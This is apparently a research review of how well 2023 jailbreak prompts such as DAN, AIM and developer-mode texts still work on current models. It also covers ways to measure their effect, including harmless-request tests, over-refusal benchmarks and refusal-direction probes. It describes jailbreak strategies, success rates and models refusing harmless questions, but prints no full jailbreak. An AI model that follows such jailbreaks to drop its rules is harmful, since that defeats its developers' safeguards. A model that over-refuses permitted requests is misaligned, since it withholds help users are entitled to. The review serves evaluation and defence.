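Many people fine-tune open models on their own material, which can weaken the models' refusals even when the material is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied how much the fine-tuning method matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, using six methods, and then tried five simple jailbreaks, including a DAN text.

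Averaged over the five attacks and all amounts of training, the success rate ranged from 6.8% to 12.4%, depending on the method and the material. Assogba and colleagues found a much higher average harm score of 32.5 for the original Llama 3.1, even though both groups used StrongREJECT's grading tools and fine-tuning should, if anything, have made the model easier to attack. A harm score and a success rate aren't quite the same measure, but the main reason for the gap is probably the choice of attacks. Assogba and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked, while the other group used five short prompts, including a one-line role-play and a request to translate into Zulu.

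The two studies therefore don't give a single success rate for old jailbreaks on Llama 3.1. A researcher who selects texts that still work will get a high rate, while a fixed list from 2023 may produce a low rate on the same model.

Vennemeyer and colleagues plot separate curves for DAN. After a little training on mathematics (25,000 to 50,000 tokens), the model was about equally susceptible under all six training methods. With more training, DAN's success rate rose most steeply under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and under a method that trains the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. It stayed lowest under ORPO, which combines those two methods.

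Vennemeyer and colleagues raise the possible explanation that a model trained only to complete tasks learns to answer every prompt. If so, it would also answer more harmful requests sent without DAN, and DAN's success rate could rise even if DAN added no more than before. They tested these plain requests too, but they give the results only as another set of curves, so the difference between the two success rates can't be calculated accurately.

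The paper's ranking of the methods is also less certain than its text suggests. The paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as consistently among the more vulnerable methods, but in the averages for mathematics it had an attack success rate of 8.5%, lower than four of the other five methods. The curves and the averages may differ because the averages include the short training runs, in which the choice of method made little difference.

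A model's origin predicts its behavior less well as people train it further. Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on five small models. After 25,000 tokens of training, the results grouped mainly by model, but by 400,000 tokens they had begun to group by training method. Two companies could therefore start from the same release of Llama and end up with models that react differently to the same DAN text.

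### Whether the old texts were really old

If a researcher had updated a template to suit newer models, its results would say little about the 2023 wording.

Franco describes the role-play as DAN-style but does not print it. The six static changes come from h4rm3l, a published toolkit for building jailbreaks, and their wording may differ from any text that users shared in 2023. The low success rate therefore applies to a fixed DAN-style role-play. The original texts would probably have a similar rate, but the study doesn't establish this.

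Failure First gives the date of one DAN text but gives less information about the other 16. Assogba and colleagues document the sources of their templates more clearly. They took the templates from StrongREJECT and cite an archived copy of the Jailbreak Chat website.

Vennemeyer and colleagues print their DAN text, which appears not to have been updated. It still refers to ChatGPT by name and includes an instruction to label one reply "GPT", although they used it on Llama. In 2023, Wei and colleagues changed such names to match the target model. A test of the old wording has to keep the original names, but they may make the text less effective on another company's model. A careful test could run both versions.

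### Why small open models give way more often

The tests don't separate the effect of model size from that of age, because the small models are also older. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 all date from 2024, so even a 2026 study of them tests safety training from two years earlier. If the pilot results are right, size doesn't explain the differences among small models either, because a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters resisted DAN completely.

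Commercial models also come with protections that a downloaded model lacks. Assogba and colleagues added several protections to their four small models, which gives some idea of how much each could contribute. These are the average harm scores over the same 12 attacks:

| Model | No defence | Safety reminder in the prompt | Input filter | Extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.1 | 39.9 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
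| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8 | 36.2 | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7 | 35.9 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

The reminder was a sentence or two telling the model to answer responsibly, much as a product's system prompt might. It lowered the scores by 6 to 11 points. The filter was OpenAI's moderation service, which checked each prompt before the model saw it. It cut the score by more than half on three of the four models, without changing the models themselves.

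The last column shows that a small model can also learn to resist. The method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal state during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. The scores of two models fell below 1. But Llama 3.1's score on a test of following ordinary instructions dropped from 84.5 to 17.4. Qwen 2.5 kept most of that ability but gained less protection.

Assogba and colleagues found that instruction-following tended to fall as safety rose across the defences they tried. This trade-off makes sense for wrappers such as AIM, which consist largely of instructions. The developer of a large commercial model has to teach it to follow ordinary instructions but ignore those in a wrapper.

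The trade-off may depend on the method. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, weakened or reversed part of a model's internal computation as it wrote a reply, without changing its weights. They report that this blocked seven kinds of jailbreak with average success rates of 97.00% and 98.43% on two small open models, and that the models refused fewer harmless requests than with the other defences tested.

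A small model's internal activity can partly explain how a wrapper gets past it. Assogba and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's internal activity on the words of a harmful request alone with its activity on the same words inside a wrapper. They looked at features, recurring patterns of activity that a separate program had learned to pick out. The 25 features that ranked highest in the comparison were all weaker inside the wrapper, and 19 were absent. The wrappers seem to have worked by suppressing signals that the bare request normally sets off. A model that had learned to recognise the wrapper itself could perhaps refuse without those signals, but that is conjecture.

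Small models are sometimes safe because they fail to understand an attack, but this protects them less against DAN than against other old attacks. In the Failure First pilot, the two small models failed to decode the cipher prompts in seven of ten cases and invented a harmless message instead. GPT-5.2 could read the ciphers and refused. A DAN prompt is written in plain English, so a weak model understands enough of it to comply. The 1.5B DeepSeek model complied with three of the five DAN prompts and none of the five cipher prompts, as one would expect if its inability to read the ciphers had protected it.

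## Tests that use only harmless requests

Attack tests are a poor way to find out whether an old jailbreak phrase makes a current model refuse more often, because the leading models already refuse nearly every harmful request. Researchers can instead measure the phrase's effect with requests that are harmless however the model answers. They can publish all the replies, which are often easier to grade because some requests, such as sums, have a right answer.

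The effects a test can detect depend on how often the model refuses the same requests without the jailbreak phrase. Models answer nearly all ordinary questions, so a test using them can mainly detect added refusals. Models refuse most requests that break an assigned restriction (a harmless prohibition given to the model for the test, such as never naming a certain colour), so a test using those can mainly detect a drop in refusals. Borderline-safe requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Models refuse some and answer others, so a test using them can detect a change in either direction.

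Researchers have built tests with all of these, but none of the tests below wraps the requests in an unaltered DAN or developer-mode prompt from 2023. They provide questions, scoring methods and some evidence about how added text changes refusals. The direct evidence about the old wording still comes from a few questions asked in 2023, such as "1 + 1", which GPT-3.5 refused to answer.

### Ordinary questions

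Adding an old jailbreak phrase to a few hundred ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, would show how often the phrase makes a model refuse. This test couldn't show whether the phrase also makes the model more compliant, because the model would almost never refuse these questions without it.

The most relevant recent study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy instead of refusals to test whether jailbreaking a model makes it less capable. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly on biology, and gave the resulting prompts to five of Anthropic's Claude models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher. The other nine used role-play, injected instructions or strings of text that an algorithm had found.

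The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks for four of the configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested:

| Model | Question alone | Inside a jailbreak (average of 28) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | −20.4 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | −16.0 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | −9.2 points |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | −7.1 points |

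Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers as a share of all the questions, so refusals lowered the score as much as wrong answers did, and the drop in accuracy puts a rough upper limit on refusals. From Sonnet 4 onwards, the jailbreaks without a cipher generally lowered the models' accuracy by less than 10% of its normal level. Even if every lost answer was a refusal, these jailbreaks made the models refuse fewer than one in ten of the questions they would otherwise have got right. The drop would have been much larger if Claude had reacted to them as GPT-3.5 reacted to "1 + 1".

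The limit is weaker than it looks because, for each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the most accurate one. A jailbreak could have caused many refusals under the other nine without affecting the published score. Reporting the best result makes sense in a study of what a determined attacker could achieve, but a test of the phrase effect should fix the way of asking in advance.

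Most of the jailbreaks came from people attacking Anthropic's recent safeguards. The two closest to the 2023 texts were a cipher combined with a DAN-style amoral assistant, and a 2024 text that asked for a normal reply followed by its opposite. A model that answers questions inside an unfamiliar jailbreak might still refuse the same questions inside a famous one.

Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues ranked the 28 jailbreaks by the number of tokens they added and by the accuracy they lost. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical order. Among the nine jailbreaks without a cipher, it was 0.72. Long jailbreaks usually also contain more instructions, so length itself may not be the cause. Still, comparing a 900-token developer-mode text with a bare question would mix the effect of the phrase with any effect of length.

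A jailbreak can lower accuracy without causing refusals. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave longer biology tasks to a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, presumably one without the usual refusal training. The model had to search, call tools and pass work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, probably by disrupting the work rather than by triggering refusals. A test of DAN on ordinary questions should therefore record refusals and wrong answers separately.

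### Borderline-safe requests

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse it. Questions like this can show whether adding a jailbreak phrase makes refusals more or less common, if the model refuses some of them and answers others without the phrase.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 such questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use violent figures of speech, while others ask about video games or historical events. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by only a few words, to catch models that answer everything. Three of the researchers labelled the replies, and they counted a reply as a partial refusal if it combined refusing with answering. These are the results for the safe questions:

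| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

The two Llama rows come from the same model, as do the two Mistral rows. Only the system prompt differs, and it changed the rate of full refusals by 24 points on Llama 2 and by about 9 on Mistral. XSTest can therefore detect the effect of a fixed piece of text, at least when the text is about safety.

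Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model responds too strongly to particular words and too little to their meaning in context. The same could happen with jailbreak phrases. A model trained to refuse many harmful prompts containing the name DAN might also refuse a gardening question that appears next to the name. XSTest doesn't include such prompts, but researchers could easily put its questions inside a DAN text.

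A phrase can have little room to reduce refusals, as the GPT-4 row shows. The 6.4% refusal rate represents 16 questions, 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. If a phrase eliminated all 16 refusals, the result would mostly show that it works on one odd topic.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, report that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of the XSTest questions properly, so refusal rates on that test are now too close to zero to compare some models. To make harder questions, they had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

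Cui and colleagues tested 32 models. Refusal rates on the hard set covered almost the whole possible range:

| Model | Refusal rate on the hard set |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 38.4% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |

No single set of questions suits every model. An old jailbreak phrase could not have added refusals to this set on Claude 2.1, and could hardly have removed any on Llama 3.1 70B. The hard set would have worked well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester would need a pilot run to find out whether a set suits a model released in 2026.

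If the tester uses the pilot to pick out requests that the model refused, some of those refusals will have happened by chance, so the refusal rate will tend to fall on the next run with or without the phrase. The tester should therefore run the control again alongside the phrase and compare the phrase's results only with the new control results.

The GPT-3.5 results give no sign that a general increase in caution explains the reversal that Shen and colleagues found between June and November 2023. GPT-3.5 refused far fewer borderline requests in January 2024 than in June 2023. The comparison is indirect because Cui and colleagues did not test the November version, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 became less tolerant of jailbreak texts while becoming more tolerant of suspicious-looking questions.

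Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the OR-Bench prompts that pass the vote are harmful. The proportion is probably higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Anyone who wants a test with only harmless requests would have to read through the set and remove the harmful ones.

WildJailbreak is more relevant to this question because it includes harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports 78,710 of them. The rest of the dataset's 262,000 prompt-reply pairs cover plain harmful requests, harmful requests in jailbreak form, and plain harmless requests that look harmful.

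*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, used GPT-4 to extract about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and grouped them into about 5,700 kinds. It then created the jailbreaks by prompting a language model to rewrite plain requests using a random selection of these tactics. Because the wording is new each time, the harmless jailbreaks are useful for testing whether jailbreak strategies in general make a model refuse, but they can't show whether the exact words of DAN do.

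WildJailbreak is also training data. It includes harmless jailbreaks so that a model trained on the harmful ones does not learn to refuse everything in that form. A model trained on the dataset may answer these prompts easily because it has seen them before. Testers should either check for the prompts in the model's training data, if it is published, or write new ones.

### Assigned restrictions

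Suppose a system prompt tells a model never to name the colour green, and the user asks what colour grass is. If the model normally declines but answers "green" when the question is placed inside a DAN text, the text has made it drop a rule. This is the closest harmless equivalent of what people wanted from DAN in 2023. Because the model normally declines, the test can also detect whether a phrase reduces refusals.

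*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of this kind called RuLES. It has 14 scenarios with 19 rules. Nine forbid something, such as revealing a password, and ten require something. A short program checks whether each reply breaks a rule, so no human or language model has to judge.

The test cases come in three sets. In 475, the rule appears in a conversation about something unrelated. Another 475 include a direct request to break the rule, and 745 are mostly attempts to trick the model. In some of the tricks, the user says the rule has changed or asks the model to simulate a situation. These resemble the developer-mode claim and the persona assertion, but Mu and colleagues wrote them for the scenarios instead of copying the 2023 texts.

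Llama 2 7B Chat obeyed the prohibitions in 82% of the direct-request cases and 50% of the cases designed to trick it. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 43% and 46%. Mistral broke the rules so often when asked directly that the tricks appear to have added nothing. A test can show that a phrase makes a model break a rule only if the model usually follows the rule without the phrase. Unlike most of the tricks, the direct requests came after some unrelated conversation, so even the Llama result doesn't isolate the effect of the tricks.

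Mu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make models break the rules. They added a string to the same direct requests and measured how often the model still obeyed the prohibitions. The rate fell from 69.6% to 17.0% on Vicuna 7B and from 38.5% to 14.1% on Llama 2 7B Chat. A test with harmless rules can therefore detect a strong attack, and researchers could run the same test with a fixed phrase from 2023 instead of the string.

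RuLES would need two changes for that purpose. Mu and colleagues stopped each reply after 100 tokens, which could cut off the second of the two answers that some of the 2023 texts are meant to produce. The check for broken prohibitions also counted only exact matches, so a model that revealed the password "Open Sesame" in lower case would pass.

A restriction can also come from training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about biology or mathematics. In one version a system prompt imposed the ban. In another, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples in which it refused such questions. These are the refusal rates for school mathematics problems before any attack:

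| How the ban was imposed | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 69.5% | 99.6% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.1% | 95.5% | not run |

The 8B model ignored the system prompt and answered about 30% of the problems without any jailbreak. An attack with a 40% success rate would therefore have added only about 10 percentage points.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack, including PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write new prompts. One attack was a sentence added to the system prompt that told the model to answer questions on the banned topic. On the 70B model, it lifted the system-prompt ban without making the answers less accurate. A test of DAN therefore needs a plain instruction like this as an extra control. If "you may now name colours" works as well as DAN, the model is following the latest instruction and DAN's particular wording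 has no added effect.

The study's main finding concerned the quality of the answers. Nikolić and colleagues defined the jailbreak tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy,

where the jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions that the model did not refuse. The 70B model normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR had a tax of up to 91%, which would leave the model solving only about 8% of those it attempted. An attack can evidently get a model to talk about a forbidden subject without getting a useful answer. If a tester counts only refusals, such an attack will look like a complete success.

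A DAN text may reduce accuracy much less than PAIR does, because it leaves the question unchanged. The 2026 results from Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the most capable models lose little accuracy on single questions. But a persona that tells the model to invent answers, as some developer-mode texts do, could still lower accuracy.

### Five versions of each prompt

Choosing the right requests still leaves the problem of the control. A DAN text adds length, a character, a claim that the rules no longer apply, and a particular set of famous words. To separate them, a tester can send every request in five versions:

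1. the request alone
2. the request with neutral text of the same length as the old wrapper
3. the request inside an ordinary persona of that length, such as a museum guide who has no special freedom from rules
4. the request inside a reworded version of the old text, with the same strategy and none of its distinctive phrases
5. the request inside the exact old text

Here is an invented example with borderline-safe requests:

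| Version | Refusal rate | Change from the previous version | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 10% | | |
| Neutral text | 12% | +2 points | Length |
| Ordinary persona | 12% | 0 points | Persona |
| Reworded old phrase | 13% | +1 point | Strategy |
| Exact old phrase | 20% | +7 points | Exact wording |

The four changes add up to 10 points, the full difference between the request alone and the exact text. A tester who compared only those two versions would have attributed all 10 points to the old phrase. With the reworded text as the matched control, the phrase effect is +7 points. The 1-point change from the strategy could easily be chance unless the test is very large.

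The design is even more useful when the parts of a wrapper have opposite effects. If the five refusal rates were 40%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 40%, the strategy would have lowered refusals by 10 points and the familiar wording would have raised them by the same amount. A tester who compared only the bare request with the exact old text would see no difference and might conclude that the model ignores the wrapper, even though a reworded version would still work. Shen and colleagues found something similar in November 2023, when light rewording restored much of the old texts' success.

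The quality of the result depends mostly on the fourth version, the paraphrase, because jailbreak texts contain a lot that rewording could lose. *WildTeaming at Scale* counted an average of 6.6 tactics per text in 666 jailbreak templates labelled DAN. If the paraphrase leaves out a threat or a points system, the last step will measure the effect of the missing tactic as well as the effect of the wording. Several independent paraphrases would help, because the tester could check whether they produce similar results. The tester should also use more than one neutral text, in case the model reacts to the subject of a particular passage.

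The developer-mode claim needs a different third version, since it relies on a special mode more than on a character. A harmless mode, such as one that gives every answer as a recipe, would match it better than a museum guide. For an assigned restriction, the tester should add a sixth version, the plain instruction to ignore the rule.

All versions of the prompt should use the same requests, the same position in the conversation and the same settings. Each prompt should go in a new conversation, and the graders should not know which version produced the reply. The names of characters and modes may have to be removed before grading, because a reply signed "DAN" reveals the version.

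Repeated runs are useful because a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Cui and colleagues found that changing the amount of randomness in the replies barely affected overall refusal rates, which stayed between 95.5% and 96.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. But both models in that check refused most prompts at every setting, and a model that refuses about half of them could vary more. Many individual replies can also change while the average stays stable.

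Even a careful version of this design doesn't perfectly separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the strategy. For example, the strategy might have a stronger effect when the model recognises the wording. Part of the 7 points would then come from the combination, but the table assigns all of them to the wording because the wording changed last.

### Would harmful requests give the same result?

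The main objection to these tests is that a model may refuse harmless and harmful requests for different reasons. A persona assertion could get it to name a forbidden colour without affecting its refusal to help with a weapon. The test would then show a large effect that has no bearing on safety. The test could also miss a phrase that weakens refusals of harmful requests but has no effect on harmless ones.

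There is good evidence for this objection. Mu and colleagues found that the open models Llama 2 and Gemma did worse on RuLES after their developers had trained them into safe and helpful chat models. If obeying an arbitrary rule and refusing harmful requests were the same skill, safety training should have improved both.

In Shen and colleagues' tests of PaLM 2, the old jailbreak prompts had opposite effects on questions about illegal activity and questions about political lobbying. A tester who had used only the lobbying questions would have got the direction of the effect wrong for the questions about illegal activity.

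Ordinary questions are the right way to test whether a DAN text causes a model to refuse ordinary questions. The objection applies only when a tester uses harmless requests to predict whether the phrase would get the model to help with harmful ones.

Borderline-safe requests best support that prediction, because a model that refuses them is probably misapplying its safety training. In OR-Bench, models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, this correlation is across models, so a phrase could still change how often a given model refuses one kind of request without changing how often it refuses the other.

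A smaller experiment by Cui and colleagues is more relevant because it changed the text and kept the model the same. They added a system prompt telling four models to be both helpful and safe. With it, all four refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, but in very different proportions. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% and 10% more. On this evidence, testing with harmless requests can show the direction of an effect but not its size.

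Nikolić and colleagues used harmless content to test real safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite school mathematics problems to mention bombs, drug trafficking and similar subjects without changing the arithmetic, so "1 + 1" became "1 bomb + 1 bomb". If Claude 3.5 Haiku still answered a problem, they tried another subject, up to five times. The model refused 92.8% of the final problems, which they called EvilMath.

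As a control, they also rewrote the problems with unicorns, potions and other harmless but unusual things. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version, so the rewriting itself was unlikely to have made the problem unsolvable. PAIR and TAP, two attacks designed for harmful requests, then overcame the model's safety training and got it to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath problems, although its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

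A tester could use these paired problems to study the 2023 phrases without asking for anything dangerous. If a DAN text still weakens safety training, adding it should reduce refusals on the bomb version. If the model has instead learned to treat the text as a sign of a jailbreak attempt, it should cause refusals on the unicorn version, even though the arithmetic is the same.

The bomb problems still don't settle the objection, because a model may refuse them over a few alarming words. A phrase could get past that shallow reaction without changing how the model responds to someone who really wants to build a bomb. PAIR and TAP also write new prompts for each request, so their success on EvilMath doesn't show that a fixed phrase would behave the same way on both kinds of request. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own study, where they assume that accuracy losses on harmless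 biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

The prediction would be more convincing if someone checked it on models where the old texts are known to work. Assogba and colleagues' small open models are good candidates, since each of the four 2023 texts in their set succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of them. If AIM makes such a model help with harmful requests but doesn't reduce its refusals on EvilMath, EvilMath is the wrong test for that model. If refusals fall on both harmful requests and EvilMath, a null result from EvilMath on a newer model would deserve more weight. It would deserve particular weight if measurements of the newer model's response to harmful requests, taken before it writes an answer, also showed no effect.

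## Measuring refusal before an answer is written

The leading commercial models refuse nearly every harmful request and answer nearly every ordinary question, so an old jailbreak phrase could change a model's tendency to refuse without changing any of its replies. Two measurements can detect such a shift before the answer appears. One uses the probabilities of the possible first words, and the other uses the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt.

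The studies below show how one could use these measurements to compare an unaltered 2023 text with a matched control, and how far to trust the result, but none of them makes that comparison.

### The probability of a refusal

Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added up the probabilities of words that typically begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", at the first position of the answer. If that total is P, then

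log-odds of refusing = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

The log-odds are zero when P is 50%, positive when a refusal is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely. They are most useful when P is close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but it increases the odds of refusing from 99:1 to 999:1, and the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

In this invented example, every refusal begins with "I" and no other answer does:

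| Request | Added text | Probability of "I" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Control | 99% | 4.6 |
| Harmful | Old phrase | 80% | 1.4 |
| A sum | Control | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| A sum | Old phrase | 5% | −2.9 |

If the software always picks the most likely word, the model refuses the harmful request and answers the sum with either text, so the phrase effect is zero for both. But the phrase lowered the log-odds of refusal by 3.2 for the harmful request and raised them by 4.0 for the sum, making the model less certain in both cases.

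Chatbots often pick words partly at random instead. The harmful request would then get a different opening about one time in five, and repeated runs would reveal the change. A rise in the chance of refusal from 99% with the control text to 99.9% with the phrase would be much harder to see. In 200 runs, the control text would give on average two openings that weren't refusals, and the phrase would usually give none. Comparing the probabilities directly shows the difference after the model has processed each prompt once.

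The first word a real model is likely to write can differ sharply between harmful and harmless requests. According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at only 0.26.

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of these probabilities. Users of a commercial model can see only what the provider's API returns, which may be no probabilities at all or only those of a few most likely words. A short list isn't enough if the refusal words are too unlikely to appear on it, as they would be after an arithmetic question.

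### What an opening word can miss

A response that begins with "I" may be a refusal or an offer such as "I'd be happy to help", and the words that distinguish them come later. In the refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces word by word, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot" or "don't" starts at the seventh.

Longer openings are more specific, but they miss refusals that start differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't" on Llama 3.2 3B. That opening accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts. But the probability had an AUROC of only 0.764, which means a randomly chosen refused prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time.

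*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities of several whole phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "I" has a probability of 0.9, and "cannot" has a probability of 0.5 after "I", then "I cannot" has a probability of 0.45.

*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that someone still has to write the list. A list made for one model may not suit another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the most typical opening word for refusals by Qwen3 1.7B was "as". The model gave those refusals because it didn't know the answer, and the study did not test whether safety refusals work the same way. A tester should therefore build the list from the model's own refusals of the kind under study.

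Some of the 2023 texts also distort this measurement because they tell the model to start its reply with a label, such as "GPT". If the model does so, the probability of "I" as the first word falls sharply, even when the words after the label are a refusal. The log-odds would then move a long way towards compliance only because the layout of the reply had changed.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a measure that would partly avoid this. It compares the probabilities of eight refusal words, including "sorry" and "cannot", with those of eight compliance words, including "sure" and "here". A label is in neither list, so its probability isn't counted. But if the label has 99% of the probability, the result depends on how the last 1% is divided among words the model was unlikely to write. A control text that asks for the same label would work better, because the layout would then affect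 both readings.

### The refusal direction

A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and prompts that the model handles similarly tend to have points close together.

Arditi and colleagues looked for the difference between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. They averaged the activity at a chosen layer and token position over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

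refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

A new prompt's position along this direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction (scaled to length 1). Suppose each prompt had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the harmful average was (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a position of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average 1.4. If a harmful request inside an old wrapper is at (3, 2), its position is 3.4. The wrapper has moved it 60% of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one.

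Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and evidence that it helps cause refusals. In one small model, they also tested a jailbreak string that an algorithm had found. Adding the string to harmful requests moved them towards the harmless end of the direction, while adding random text did not. The same comparison would work for a DAN text, with neutral text of equal length as the control.

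Details of the method can change what the direction represents. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, followed Arditi and colleagues and compared 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. It takes readings at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B and at the fifth from the end in Llama 3.1 8B, so raw readings from the two models aren't comparable.

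The choice of prompts matters because recognising harm and refusing seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while no longer refusing it. The reverse might happen with "1 + 1" inside an old wrapper, where the refusal reading could be strong despite little sign of harm in the sum itself. A tester with only the harmful-minus-harmless direction could not tell these two cases apart.

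*Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal in the same model. If so, a phrase could affect refusal without changing the model's position along the one direction being measured. The single direction is still a useful measure, but finding no change along it is weaker evidence than Arditi and colleagues' title suggests.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

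Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak will work, instead of measuring refusal. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks included the 2023 texts. A developer-mode text had the highest success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%, and AIM had the highest on Ministral 8B, at over 90%.

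The probes used only the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new examples of attack types used in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

Kirch and colleagues then left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for the ten most successful methods. For four of the five models, average accuracy on the missing method was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and type of probe. Accuracy stayed higher on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, at 74% to 79%.

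Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, which are specific to the model and often too complex for a single direction to capture. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) similarly find that certain components in four open models contribute to one particular attack, which puts the request in the past tense.

The probes may also have learned to recognise particular attacks rather than detect anything about refusal. AIM worked on Ministral more than nine times in ten, so a probe could predict success well just by recognising AIM. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting whether an unfamiliar attack would work. In a 2024 version of the study, Kirch, Field and Casper found that internal activity clusters by attack method, which would make this shortcut easy to learn.

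The labels are uncertain too, and a probe can't be more reliable than the labels it is trained on. AIM's success rate on Gemma 7B is 66% in the 2024 version, but no attack exceeds 35% on that model in the 2025 version, so the set-up or the grading evidently changed.

Given the failure on unseen attacks, a probe trained on ciphers and optimised strings can't be trusted on 2023 phrases such as DAN. Its training data should include DAN texts that worked and ones that failed, but there are no successful examples for a current model that always refuses them. The method therefore works best on models that DAN sometimes jailbreaks, which ordinary attack tests can already show.

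The evidence is more encouraging on whether a result from one model carries over to another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each of the 10,329 prompts. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal activity, and checked how much the two sets overlapped.

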